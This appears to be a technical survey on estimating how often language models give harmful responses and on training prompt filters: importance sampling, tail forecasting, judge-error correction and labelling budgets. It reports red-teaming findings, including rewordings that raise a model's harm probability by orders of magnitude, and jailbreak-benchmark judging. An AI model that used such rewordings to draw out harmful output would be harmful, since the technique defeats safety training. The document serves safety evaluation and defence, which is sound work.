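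Liu and colleagues tested the method independently on Llama 3.1 8B, using 1,024 draws and five repetitions. Its average estimates were off by 31%, 44% and 129% in three categories of harm. I would not read much into this, because the proposal seems to have been badly tuned. In the first two categories, the proposal gave harmful responses less often than the target did (2.3% and 1.9% of draws, against 2.6% and 3.8%). A single run of plain sampling with the same number of draws would have had a standard error of about 19% and 16% in those categories (author's calculation).

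Their own method, weighted ensemble sampling, uses only the target. It pauses generation at several points and groups the partial responses by how likely they seem to turn harmful. It then copies some of those that seem more likely to turn harmful and drops some of the others, adjusting the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. Its errors in the same three categories were 14%, 16% and 26%. For an event with a probability of about 0.00001 in a tiny story-writing model, the best version of the method needed about half as many draws as plain sampling.

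This approach lets the builder reuse the responses if the definition of harm changes. When Liu and colleagues widened the definition of a toxic story, weighted ensemble estimates that used the model's internal state were within about 2%, while estimates from the old proposal-based samples were about 60% too low. A proposal designed for one kind of harm may hardly ever produce another, so a builder who uses a proposal may have to sample again when the safety policy changes.

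Other researchers have studied much rarer events, but not harmful responses. Yang and colleagues trained the proposal without needing examples of the event, and tested this method on events as rare as one in a billion in models of up to 2.6 billion parameters. They chose events whose probability they could check, such as the appearance of particular words. For the rarest events, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, including the computation used for training. The 95th-percentile error still averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 16. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) repeatedly rewrote the end of a response to reach unusual text, and measured how often a tiny story model writes something very hard to read.

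The best estimator depends partly on which errors matter most. For a harm filter, underestimates are more dangerous because they let harmful prompts through. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compares methods for estimating how often random inputs trigger a given token. The method that tended to overestimate did best when underestimates were penalized heavily, but often did worse than another method when the penalties for both errors were about equal. The commonly used Itakura-Saito loss penalizes an estimate that is ten times too low 4.8 times as heavily as one that is ten times too high (author's calculation). The loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, so Parulekar and Liu propose a similar one that stays finite.

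### What the builder needs

Angell and colleagues' method requires access to the model's weights, so builders who can access a model only through a company's interface cannot use it. The method also requires computing the target probabilities at the sampling settings used in deployment.

Every estimate depends on the judge, and Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges make mistakes. They tested only single-turn requests, on models that are small by current standards and do not reason before answering. They give formulas for conversations and reasoning models but did not test them. Those cases may be harder, because a long chain of reasoning adds thousands of token ratios to the product.

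Importance sampling also produces far more harmful text than plain sampling of a well-behaved model. The builder has to store this text safely and keep it separate from ordinary training data. In the first example above, half the proposal's responses are harmful, so using them as single-draw labels would make p look like 0.5 instead of 0.0001.

### Small changes in wording

Angell and colleagues also had another model, Grok 3, write 25 rewordings of each request. Grok refused four of the 313, leaving 309. The rewordings often changed the estimated harm probability by several orders of magnitude, even though they were not attempts to defeat safety training. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.00000013 to 0.28 when "best way" became "leading method" and a few other words changed.

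The exact size of such a jump is unreliable because 10,000 plain draws are too few to check an estimate of 0.00000013. The highest of 25 estimates is also likely an overestimate. However, fresh plain samples confirmed that the effect is large. The table shows the share of 100 requests that led to at least one harmful response in 100 draws.

| Model | Original wording | Most harmful rewording |
|---|---|---|
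| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 17% | 64% |

Some rewordings changed the stated intent of a request as well as its style. In one original request, a customer wanted to dispute a credit card charge to "trick" a shop into giving a refund. In the reworded version, the customer didn't mention a trick and asked how to proceed legally. Part of the increase may therefore come from requests that sound more innocent.

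A builder should therefore treat a harm probability as a property of one wording, not of the whole request. Suppose a request has 26 wordings, of which 25 have a harm probability of 0.0001 and one has a harm probability of 0.28. A builder who labels one wording at random will almost always conclude that the request is safe. The average over all 26 is about 0.011 (author's calculation), but a user who finds the worst wording gets a harmful response 28% of the time. Sampling more responses to the wording the builder labeled would make its estimate more precise without revealing the dangerous one.

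Most of the wordings the filter scores will not have been in its training data. If it gives all 26 wordings of a request the same score, that score can be right on average and still badly wrong for the one most likely to produce harm. To learn the difference, the filter would need labels for several wordings of the same request.

### Forecasting the worst of many future prompts

A builder can never test every prompt that users will send. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast the highest harm probability among many future prompts from the highest values in a much smaller sample. They convert each prompt's p to a score,

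ψ = −ln(−ln p)

and take the ten prompts with the highest scores. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly in a straight line at the high end. Jones and colleagues fit that line and extend it to rarer prompts.

If the line holds, −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose in a sample of 1,000 prompts, one in 100 has a p of at least 0.0001 and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 0.001. Then −ln p falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. Multiplying by 0.75 again for each further tenfold increase gives the forecasts below (author's calculations, using two points instead of ten).

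| Number of prompts | Expected highest p, approximately | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001 | Sample |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | Sample |
| 10,000 | 0.0056 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 0.021 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 0.054 | Forecast |

No prompt in the sample comes near the harm limit of 0.02, but the forecast is that about one in 100,000 will exceed it.

Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models with machine-written requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest value among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some misses must have been very large. About a third of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% of those from a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

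In most of these tests, Jones and colleagues replaced the harm probability with the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, or a key word within it, because repeated sampling took too much compute. This proxy takes a single pass through the model, but it misses responses that give the same information in other words. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they drew 100 to 500 responses per request and counted those that contained the key word. The forecasts remained accurate, and Jones and colleagues suggested importance sampling as a way to get such estimates with less compute.

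Angell and colleagues followed that suggestion and replaced the proxy with their estimates of p. They did not extend a line, though. If F is the share of sampled prompts with a harm probability of at most t, the chance that at least one of n future prompts exceeds t is

1 − Fⁿ

For example, if 1% of the sample exceeds t, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 future prompts will exceed t (author's calculation). The formula cannot forecast values above the sample's maximum, because when t is that high, F is 1 and the predicted chance is 0.

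Their forecasts matched the results on held-out prompts well, but the test was easy. They randomly assigned 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to the sample and held out the other 70%. With 25 rewordings per request, almost every held-out prompt had another rewording of the same request in the sample (author's calculation). The result shows that the method works for new wordings of known requests, but gives little evidence about new requests.

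Forecasts are most likely to fail on new kinds of prompt. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the straight-line method on real user prompts flagged as toxic, measuring harm by the probability that a response begins with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, with 250 prompts in the sample and 2,050 held out, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

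They identify two causes of such underestimates. The tail may curve upward, so that the highest scores rise faster than the line. Or the sample may contain no examples of a rare, dangerous kind of prompt, so the line fits only the common kinds. In the running example, a random sample of 50 prompts has a 36% chance of containing none of the 200 high-risk ones (author's calculation), and the sampled scores would then not reveal a group with p = 0.6. Schwarzer and Niekum made the forecasts more accurate by fine-tuning the model, but a filter builder often has no control over the model. Deliberately including rare kinds of prompt in the sample is more practical, although the builder must then weight them by how often they occur in real traffic.

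## Separating the judge's errors from the model's randomness

The running example has assumed a perfect judge. With a real one, the recorded label varies because the model may give a harmful or a harmless response and because the judge may misread it. Drawing more responses averages out the model's randomness, but it doesn't correct a mistake the judge makes every time. If a judge always mistakes a warning about mixing cleaning products for instructions, a prompt that leads to such warnings gets the label 1 on every draw, and more draws only make the wrong estimate look more certain.

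### The observed rate and its correction

Let r be the judge's recall, the share of harmful responses that it flags, and f its false-positive rate, the share of harmless responses that it flags. The observed rate, q, is the chance that the judge flags a response to a given prompt. It follows from the formula for class-dependent noise, with w(x) = p, ρ₀ = f and ρ₁ = 1 − r:

q = r·p + f·(1 − p) = f + (r − f)·p

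Solving this for p gives

p = (q − f) / (r − f)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen correction, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

Suppose the judge in the running example has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. With one response per prompt, it gives these results on average (author's calculations).

| Group | Harm probability p | Observed rate q | Harmful responses flagged | Harmless responses flagged |
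|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 0.1% | 1.1% | 8.1 | 89.9 |
| Middle-risk | 5% | 5.5% | 36.0 | 7.6 |
| High-risk | 60% | 54.4% | 108.0 | 0.8 |
| Total | 1.7% | 2.5% | 152.1 | 98.3 |

The judge flags about 250 responses, about 98 of them wrongly, and misses 17 harmful ones. The correction recovers the true overall rate, since (0.025 − 0.01)/0.89 is about 0.017, but it does not identify which flags are wrong. The filter also has a harder pattern to learn, because a recorded 1 is now only 5 times as common among middle-risk prompts as among low-risk ones, compared with 50 times with a perfect judge.

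The harm limit also has to be adjusted for the judge's errors. A limit of 2% corresponds to an observed rate of 0.01 + 0.89 × 0.02, or about 2.8%, the kind of shift that Menon and colleagues' threshold result predicts. Blocking every prompt with an observed rate above 2% would in effect set the harm limit at 1.1% (author's calculations).

### Why false positives dominate when harm is rare

The clearest account of this problem comes from content moderation. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content violating its policies. The company draws a random sample every day, weighted towards popular and risky content, and a language model labels it. The relative error in the measured rate is approximately

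f/p − (1 − r + f)

The second term is limited because a judge can miss at most all of the harm, but the first grows without limit as p shrinks. If 0.1% of content violates a policy, and the judge catches 90% of it and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, then about half of the judge's flags are false and the measured rate is 90% too high.

For the judge in the running example, the two kinds of error cancel out at a harm probability of about 9%. The observed rate is too high below that probability and too low above it (author's calculation).

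Dobi and colleagues write the judge's instructions to minimize false positives as long as recall stays acceptable. They also collect many confirmed negatives (items that people have checked and found harmless), because a small f is hard to measure. If f is 1%, the judge wrongly flags only about 10 of 1,000 confirmed negatives, and the 95% interval for f runs from roughly 0.5% to 1.8% (author's calculation).

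In production they usually publish the uncorrected rate, and apply the correction only once f reaches about a tenth of that rate. In the running example f is 40% of the observed rate, so a builder would need to correct the observed rate. They also note that few false positives in their data are plainly innocent. Most are close to the policy line, so an inflated rate still reflects something users may dislike. That is less reassuring for a filter builder who must decide whether to block a legitimate prompt.

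Some judges have far higher error rates. The judge in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a combination of several evaluators, missed 16.4% of hazardous responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. Its task was unusually hard because the prompts were disguised and many responses were written in code or as stories. In the running example, a judge with those error rates would flag about 3,870 responses, of which only 141 would be harmful (author's calculation).

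### When a single flag counts

Even a very accurate judge can make the label "harmful at least once in k" unreliable. Suppose it wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000. If a prompt gets 10,000 responses, all harmless, the chance of at least one flag is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63% (author's calculation). A study that labels a prompt harmful after any flag could therefore report that most prompts lead to harm when none do.

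Such studies can still be right. In the 10,000-response study by Angell and colleagues, only 17.9% of requests led to at least one flag for Olmo 3 7B. The judge's false-positive rate f on that model's responses was therefore at most about 1 in 50,000, assuming it was the same for every request (author's calculation). But f may be higher for other models, and only a hand check of the flagged responses can show whether they are harmful.

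With f at 1%, the problem appears after far fewer draws. In 25 responses per prompt, a perfect judge would flag 222 of the low-risk prompts in the running example at least once, while the imperfect judge would flag about 2,160. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) recommends collecting several flagged responses before counting an attack as successful, and reports that many published gains may come from judge errors. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after correction for false positives.

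Requiring two flags in 25 responses would reduce the number of low-risk prompts labeled harmful from 2,160 to about 270, but it would also reduce the number of middle-risk prompts labeled harmful from about 600 to 320 (author's calculations). Estimating q for each prompt and then applying a correction avoids this trade-off.

### Repeated verdicts on the same response

A language model used as a judge can give different verdicts on the same prompt and response. Larsen measured this using prompts for which all five greedy responses were byte-for-byte identical, so any disagreement among the five verdicts on a prompt must come from the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

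| Model that responded | Prompts with five identical responses | Prompts with mixed verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 643 | 1 (0.2%) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 154 | 9 (5.8%) |

The judge ran at its default temperature of 1.0, which probably contributed to its inconsistency. At temperature 0, 81 Qwen prompts had mixed verdicts, and the judge alone caused at least 9 of them. If the judge were as inconsistent on all 876 prompts as on those with identical responses, it alone would produce mixed verdicts on about 51 (author's calculation), although the prompts with identical responses may not be typical. The judge's consistency differed greatly between the two models, so a builder cannot measure it on one model and assume it will be the same on another.

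Judges seem to be less consistent on other tasks. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small GPT models compared pairs of answers on 29 tasks. On average, about 14% of their verdicts flipped on repetition, but a few tasks with very high rates raised that average, and the median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most reliable judge on a chatbot benchmark gave the same judgment all three times in only 61.3% of cases. Choosing the better of two answers is often a closer call than deciding whether a response is harmful, so a harm judge is probably more consistent than these figures suggest.

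Repeating the judgment reduces only random errors. Suppose the judge has a 1% chance of falsely flagging a harmless response each time it reads it. A majority vote over three readings reduces the false-flag rate f to about 0.03%. If the judge instead falsely flags the same 1% of harmless responses every time, f stays at 1% (author's calculations).

Consistent judges can also disagree with each other. Larsen had two judges, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B, classify 35,005 responses, and they agreed on 89.1%. Claude found full compliance in 8.3% of responses and Llama in 5.6% (author's calculation from the published counts). Llama classified 940 responses as refusals that Claude classified as full compliance, and the reverse happened only 6 times. Larsen had no human labels to determine which judge was more accurate.

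### Intervals that include the judge's errors

An interval for the corrected rate has to cover three uncertainties: the sample of judged responses, the estimate of r and the estimate of f. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for it. Leaving out small-sample adjustments, the variance of the corrected rate is

[ q(1 − q)/n + p²·r(1 − r)/m₁ + (1 − p)²·f(1 − f)/m₀ ] / (r − f)²

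where n is the number of judged responses, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of harmful and harmless responses that people have confirmed. In their simulations with an imperfect judge, ordinary intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never contained the true value, while the new intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

In the running example, n is 10,000. With 100 confirmed harmful and 1,000 confirmed harmless responses, the 95% interval for the overall harm rate is about 0.9% to 2.5%. Treating r and f as exact would give 1.3% to 2.0%. Most of the extra width comes from uncertainty in f, and having 10,000 confirmed harmless responses would narrow the interval to about 1.3% to 2.1% (author's calculations).

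Lee and colleagues also work out how to divide the human labels. When the judge is fairly accurate, the best ratio of harmless to harmful responses is about

(1/q − 1) · √( f / (1 − r) )

which is about 12 to 1 in the running example (author's calculation). The builder is free to choose this ratio because the correction remains valid if harm is more common in the human-labeled set than in the judged one, as long as r and f are the same in both.

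Prediction-powered inference is an alternative that doesn't require r and f. The builder takes the judge's flagged share on the large set and subtracts the judge's average error on a small human-labeled set. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this gives a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. In the running example, with unlimited judge verdicts and people labeling a random sample, the Rogan–Gladen correction has only about 14% less variance than the human labels alone, while a tuned version of prediction-powered inference has 54% less. At f = 2%, the Rogan–Gladen estimate would be worse than the human labels alone (author's calculations).

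Prediction-powered inference is therefore the better choice for estimating an overall harm rate, provided that the human-labeled responses are a random sample of the same set. Lee and colleagues show that it becomes biased if harm is more or less common in the labeled responses than in the full set. It corrects an average, not a single prompt's rate, so a builder who wants p(x) for each prompt still needs r and f.

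A builder may only need to know whether a rate is below a limit. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) convert the limit into an observed rate, as 2% became 2.8% above, and then lower it to allow for all three uncertainties. This keeps the chance of approving a system that exceeds the limit close to a chosen level, such as 5%. With the human labels above, a system would pass only if its observed rate for the whole set were below about 2.2%. The running example has an observed rate of 2.5%, so it would fail even though its true rate is 1.7% (author's calculation). Feng, Shen and colleagues warn that the test's normal approximation may be inaccurate when failures are rare or there are very few human labels.

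Judge errors increase the number of draws needed to test a single prompt. With a perfect judge, 149 draws with no harmful responses are enough to show that p is below 2%, and 86% of low-risk prompts pass. With the imperfect judge, only about 20% of low-risk prompts would go 149 draws without a flag. A comparable test would need about 470 draws and allow at most 7 flags, even if the builder knew r and f exactly (author's calculations).

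### Where the correction breaks down

The correction divides by r − f, so it becomes unstable when a judge flags harmful responses only slightly more often than harmless ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example in which two models answered biology questions and the first model's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher. With r and f defined for correct answers instead of harmful responses, one judge's r − f was 0.38 on the second model's answers but only 0.09 on the first's. When Fiedler used one set of error rates for both models, the corrected comparison put the first model 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. The uncorrected comparison was also wrong, but by less. Although this example concerns accuracy on biology questions, it shows why a filter builder should estimate r and f again whenever the model changes.

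When a judge flags nothing (q = 0), the corrected rate is zero or negative whatever the true rate is. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automatic quality check flagged none of 100 conversations, while human review found 23 distinct defects. They conclude that a check that flags nothing provides no information about the true rate without human data. This is right when recall is unknown, but if a builder already knew from other harmful examples that recall was 90%, no flags in 100 responses would put the upper bound on p at about 3.3% (author's calculation).

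The check stayed silent because the developers had connected it only to crashes and fixed rules. The language model behind it wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, but these notes had no effect. Sending a few known harmful responses through the whole labeling system would reveal a fault like this.

The hardest case for a prompt filter is a judge whose error rates vary by prompt. Suppose f is 1% on average but 5% for prompts about chemistry. A low-risk chemistry prompt then has an observed rate of about 5.1%. Correcting with the average f lowers this only to 4.6%, still well above the harm limit. In an extreme case, the judge might flag every response to 1% of harmless prompts and no harmless responses to the rest. The corrected average for the whole set would still be right, but 90 low-risk prompts would look almost certain to cause harm (author's calculations).

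*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) handles some of this variation by grouping responses by the judge's confidence and estimating r, f and the failure rate jointly in each group. It also restricts r and f to ranges that are plausible given the human labels. On two real datasets, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 23% and 30% compared with other methods, with the largest gains when human labels were scarce. The restriction adds a small bias, which comes mostly from a wrong range for f when failures are rare. At the overall harm rate of the running example, an error in f matters about 58 times as much as an equal error in r (author's calculation).

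### Auditing the judge

A builder can put these results into practice in four steps.

1. Judge the same responses again. Rerunning the judge on about 1,000 stored responses shows how many verdicts change by chance. If many do, the builder can lower the judge's temperature or take a majority of three verdicts. It is also worth counting how often the judge gives no verdict. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of how models handle human rights, one judge's own safety filter often refused to assess the problematic cases, and discarding such cases would make a model look safer than it is.

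2. Audit a random sample of both verdicts by hand. The reviewers should not see the judge's verdict. If u is the share of audited flagged responses that are harmful and v is the same share for unflagged ones, then

   r = q·u / (q·u + (1 − q)·v)

   f = q·(1 − u) / (q·(1 − u) + (1 − q)·(1 − v))

In the running example, auditing all 250 flagged responses gives f to within about 0.2 percentage points. A random sample would need nearly 10,000 human labels to be as precise. Recall is harder to estimate, because 1,000 unflagged responses contain fewer than two harmful ones on average (author's calculations). The builder can add harmful responses from high-risk prompts, but these may be easier to recognize, which would make recall look too high. At least two people should review each response, since one may be much stricter than the other, as in the audit by Mishra and colleagues.

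3. Estimate r and f separately for each harm category. With ten categories, 250 flagged responses leave only about 25 per category, so small categories need extra labels or a shared estimate. The sample should come from the same mix of prompts as the judged data, or the builder should reweight it. Dobi and colleagues do this because a judge may make more mistakes on risky content.

4. Correct the observed rates. For a category with many responses, the builder can apply the Rogan–Gladen formula directly. For a single prompt with few draws, the formula can give impossible answers, such as −1.1% for no flags in 10 responses. It is better to keep the raw count and calculate its probability for each possible p, using q = f + (r − f)·p as the chance of a flag. A Beta distribution can still describe how p varies between prompts, but the simple rule for updating it no longer applies, so the builder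 has to calculate the estimate numerically.

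## Training the filter and spending the labelling budget

After sampling and judging responses, a builder has a count of harmful ones for each prompt, such as 1 out of 10. What the filter learns from these counts depends on how the builder turns them into labels and on the loss that compares the labels with the filter's scores.

### Losses that lead to the right score

As noted earlier, squared loss and log loss (cross-entropy) both lead a filter to score each prompt at its harm probability, p. For a score of s, the log loss gives a penalty of −ln(s) for a harmful response and −ln(1 − s) for a harmless one, so the expected loss is

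−p·ln(s) − (1 − p)·ln(1 − s)

The slope of this curve is (s − p) / (s(1 − s)), which is negative when s is below p and positive when s is above p, so the only minimum is at s = p. Statisticians call losses with this property strictly proper scoring rules.

Squared loss and log loss penalize errors differently. Suppose a filter gives a middle-risk prompt a score of 0.001 instead of 0.05, and a high-risk prompt a score of 0.65 instead of 0.6. Each error adds about 0.0025 to the expected squared loss. The first adds 0.148 to the expected log loss and the second adds 0.005, so log loss penalizes the first about 27 times as heavily as the second (author's calculations). With a harm limit of 0.02, the first error lets a dangerous prompt through and the second changes nothing, so log loss is the better choice at that limit.

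### One label per response or one per prompt

A builder with k responses to a prompt can make k training examples, each with its own 0 or 1, or a single example with a soft label equal to the harmful share, h/k. With log loss, the total for the k separate examples is

−h·ln(s) − (k − h)·ln(1 − s) = k · [ −(h/k)·ln(s) − (1 − h/k)·ln(1 − s) ]

The expression in brackets is the log loss for the soft label, so the two methods train the same filter if each soft label has a weight of k. With squared loss, the k separate examples also add a term for the spread of the labels around their average, but this term does not depend on s, so it does not affect training.

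The weights can matter a lot if the number of responses per prompt depends on the results, though they make no difference if every prompt has the same number. Suppose a builder draws up to 10 responses to each prompt but stops at the first harmful one. For middle-risk prompts, the unweighted soft labels average about 13%, because a prompt that gives a harmful response on the first draw gets a label of 1. With weights, the average is the correct value, 5% (author's calculation).

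The builder should also train on the raw counts rather than the Beta-based estimates from the previous sections. Those estimates pull each prompt towards the average of the set, and the filter already pools similar prompts, so using them would in effect pool the prompts twice. With one response per prompt and the Beta distribution fitted to the running example, the estimates would give middle-risk prompts an average label of about 3% and high-risk prompts about 24%, instead of 5% and 60% (author's calculation).

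*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) is an early example of using separate labels. The task was to predict from a question alone whether a language model would answer it correctly. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each question at temperature 1 and made a training example from each, as "a simple way of approximating a soft label using many hard labels". They found that the noisy labels made an unusually large batch important, and used 7,680 examples per training step.

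Batch size should matter even more when harm is rare. In the running example, 58% of randomly chosen batches of 32 single-draw labels would contain no harmful responses, while a batch of 7,680 would contain about 130 harmful responses (author's calculations).

### What other labels teach the filter

Majority and at-least-once labels train different filters because, with either loss, a filter learns the probability that a prompt gets the label 1. The table shows the scores a perfectly trained filter would give with five responses per prompt (author's calculations).

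| Group | Separate or soft labels | Majority of 5 | At least once in 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 0.1% | Almost 0 | 0.5% |
| Middle-risk | 5% | 0.12% | 22.6% |
| High-risk | 60% | 68.3% | 99.0% |

With a cutoff of 0.02, a filter trained on majority labels would allow every middle-risk prompt. The builder could in principle lower the cutoff, but a prompt exactly at the harm limit has a harmful majority in only about one in 13,000 sets of five. No realistic dataset has enough such prompts for the filter to learn such a small probability.

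The at-least-once label is easier to convert. A harm limit of 2% corresponds to a cutoff of 9.6%, and leaving the cutoff at 2% would lower the effective harm limit to 0.4% (author's calculations). The conversion is exact only if the filter can distinguish prompts with different harm probabilities.

Some image benchmarks use a stricter rule than a majority. Six-CD, for example, keeps a prompt only if at least four of five generations are unsafe (*InGuard*, 2026). In the running example, this rule would keep about 67 high-risk prompts and almost certainly no middle-risk ones (author's calculation), so a filter trained on those prompts would have no harmful examples from the middle group. The rule also doesn't guarantee that the prompts stay dangerous with other models. On the five image models *InGuard* tested, the share of risky images from Six-CD's pornographic prompts ranged from 11% to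 55%.

Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, compare majority labels with separate labels mathematically. In their main model, m people label each example independently, and the probability of each label follows a logistic curve. Training on all the labels gives calibrated scores, while training on the majority vote gives scores that are too extreme, with log-odds (the logarithm of s/(1 − s)) too large by a factor that grows roughly with √m. The table above shows a similar effect, with a majority of 5 multiplying the log-odds by about 2.3 for middle-risk prompts and 1.9 for high-risk ones, where √5 is about 2.2 (author's calculations).

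In this model, the estimated boundary between the two classes is also more precise with separate labels. Its variance falls in proportion to 1/m, compared with only 1/√m for majority votes. Cheng and colleagues found the same advantages for separate labels in experiments on two real datasets and one partly synthetic one.

Majority votes have an advantage when the assumed curve is wrong, because the variance keeps shrinking as m grows, whereas with separate labels it stops shrinking. This is a good reason to use majority votes in ordinary classification. It is much less useful for a harm filter, because the advantage applies at the boundary where a label of 1 becomes more likely than a label of 0, and a filter with a limit of 0.02 needs an accurate score far from that boundary.

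### More prompts or more responses per prompt

A builder who can afford 10,000 responses could send 10,000 prompts once each or 1,000 prompts ten times each. The simplest way to compare these plans is to see how well they estimate the average harm rate. If the builder draws n prompts at random from ordinary traffic and k responses to each, the variance of the estimate is

Var(p)/n + E[p(1 − p)]/(nk)

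The first term comes from the choice of prompts, because another sample of prompts might be riskier. The second comes from the randomness of the responses. Extra prompts reduce both terms, but extra responses to the same prompts reduce only the second.

In the running example, Var(p) is 0.0071 and E[p(1 − p)] is 0.0095. The table assumes that traffic has the same mix of groups as the 10,000 prompts (author's calculations).

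| Prompts, n | Responses per prompt, k | Standard error of the harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.13 percentage points |
| 5,000 | 2 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.85 |

Even unlimited responses to 1,000 prompts would leave a standard error of 0.27 points, about twice that of 10,000 single responses.

The builder can estimate both terms by drawing two responses to each prompt in a pilot sample. E[p(1 − p)] is half the share of prompts with one harmful and one harmless response. Var(p) is the share with two harmful responses minus the square of the overall harm rate. In the running example, about 190 of 10,000 pairs would have one harmful response and 74 would have two, which gives the values above (author's calculation).

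The formula applies to training because a filter in effect estimates the average harm rate of prompts that look alike to it. If those prompts vary in their harm probability p, spreading the same number of responses over more prompts improves the estimate. If they all have the same p, the first term is zero and only the total number of responses matters. New prompts also expose the filter to new wordings. So when a new prompt costs no more than another response to an old one, there is little reason to sample a prompt repeatedly for ordinary training data.

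Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, reach a similar conclusion about test data. They prove that when a fixed number of noisy labels is used to find the better of two classifiers, collecting one label per example beats taking a majority vote over several, provided the total number of labels is large enough. They also checked nearly five billion combinations of settings numerically and found no exceptions.

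Suppose each label is right 75% of the time. Taking the majority of three labels per example raises this to 84%, which makes the measured difference between the classifiers 1.375 times as large. Using the same labels on three times as many examples instead, one per example, reduces the random error by a factor of 1.73, which is the larger gain (author's calculation).

This theorem requires every label to be right more often than wrong. At a harm limit of 0.02, single-draw labels are right for only 5% of middle-risk prompts, and a majority of five is right for about one in 860 (author's calculation). However, one response per prompt is still enough to compare filters if the builder measures squared loss instead of accuracy. The expected squared loss is

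(s − p)² + p(1 − p)

and the second part is the same for every filter, so the filter with the lowest expected loss is the one whose scores are closest to p.

The evidence on training with repeated human labels is more mixed, and Dorner and Hardt cite studies on both sides. Sheng and colleagues (2008) found that repeated labels gave better decision trees when labels were very noisy. Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021) found the opposite for fine-tuning language models with realistic noise. In both studies the noise came from annotators' mistakes, whereas a filter that estimates p needs to learn from the randomness of a model's responses.

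### When repeated responses are worth the cost

Repeated responses become worthwhile when prompts are expensive. If a new prompt costs c_p and a judged response costs c_r, the number of responses that gives the most precise harm rate for the money is

k = √( (c_p / c_r) · E[p(1 − p)] / Var(p) )

At Broadwater's price of about $0.00008 per response, the best number of responses in the running example would be about 13 for a prompt that cost one cent and about 280 for a prompt that an expert wrote for $5. The exact number is not very important, because going from 1 response to 10 reduces the variance by 51%, and adding more can never reduce it by more than 57% in total (author's calculations). For prompts from existing logs, which cost almost nothing, one response each is best.

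Extra draws also help with prompts near the harm limit, where adaptive draws can settle a close decision. They help most with unusual prompts, because the filter has few similar ones to pool. Extra draws for these prompts do not bias the training labels as long as the builder weights the labels by k.

*Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) describes a related strategy for human labels, which stops collecting labels for an example once the answer seems certain enough. In simulations with 15,000 labels, this left enough labels to cover about 50% more examples in one setting and 23% more in another. A harm filter would need a different stopping rule, because one based on certainty about the majority label would use the most labels on prompts with p near 0.5, which are already far above the limit.

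Repeated responses in a test set show which prompts exceed the limit. A single response per prompt is enough to rank filters by squared loss, but not to tell whether a filter was right to allow a particular prompt. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* trained its classifier on separate labels for individual answers, but tested the classifier's scores against the share of 30 answers that were correct. Dorner and Hardt also make an exception to their advice when the exact error rate matters more than the ranking.

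Repeats can also limit the damage when a filter memorizes its training data. With ten responses per prompt, the memorized score would be h/10, a rough estimate of p, instead of 0 or 1. Stopping training when the log loss on held-out prompts begins to rise takes fewer labels, and single-draw labels are good enough for that check.

The builder must also decide how much to pay for each verdict. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) compared labels costing $1 with less accurate ones costing $0.10, averaging results over five yes-or-no tasks. Buying only cheap labels worked best with a budget of $64 or less, a mixture worked best between $256 and about $1,000, and only expensive labels worked best above that. A harm filter's builder has a similar choice between human reviewers and an automatic judge. I would not rely on these dollar amounts, though, because none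 of the five tasks involved harm, and a builder who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them.

### Experiments with one and many responses

No published experiment seems to have compared the same harm filter trained on single-draw and many-draw labels. The closest evidence comes from query routing, where a classifier, called a router, sends each question to either a small, cheap model or a large, expensive one. Like a prompt filter, a router must predict from the prompt alone how a random response will turn out.

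In *Hybrid LLM* (2024), Ding, Mallick and colleagues first trained a router on one response from each model per question. They labelled each question 1 if the small model's response scored at least as well as the large model's, and 0 otherwise. Because responses vary, they then designed a second router to account for that randomness.

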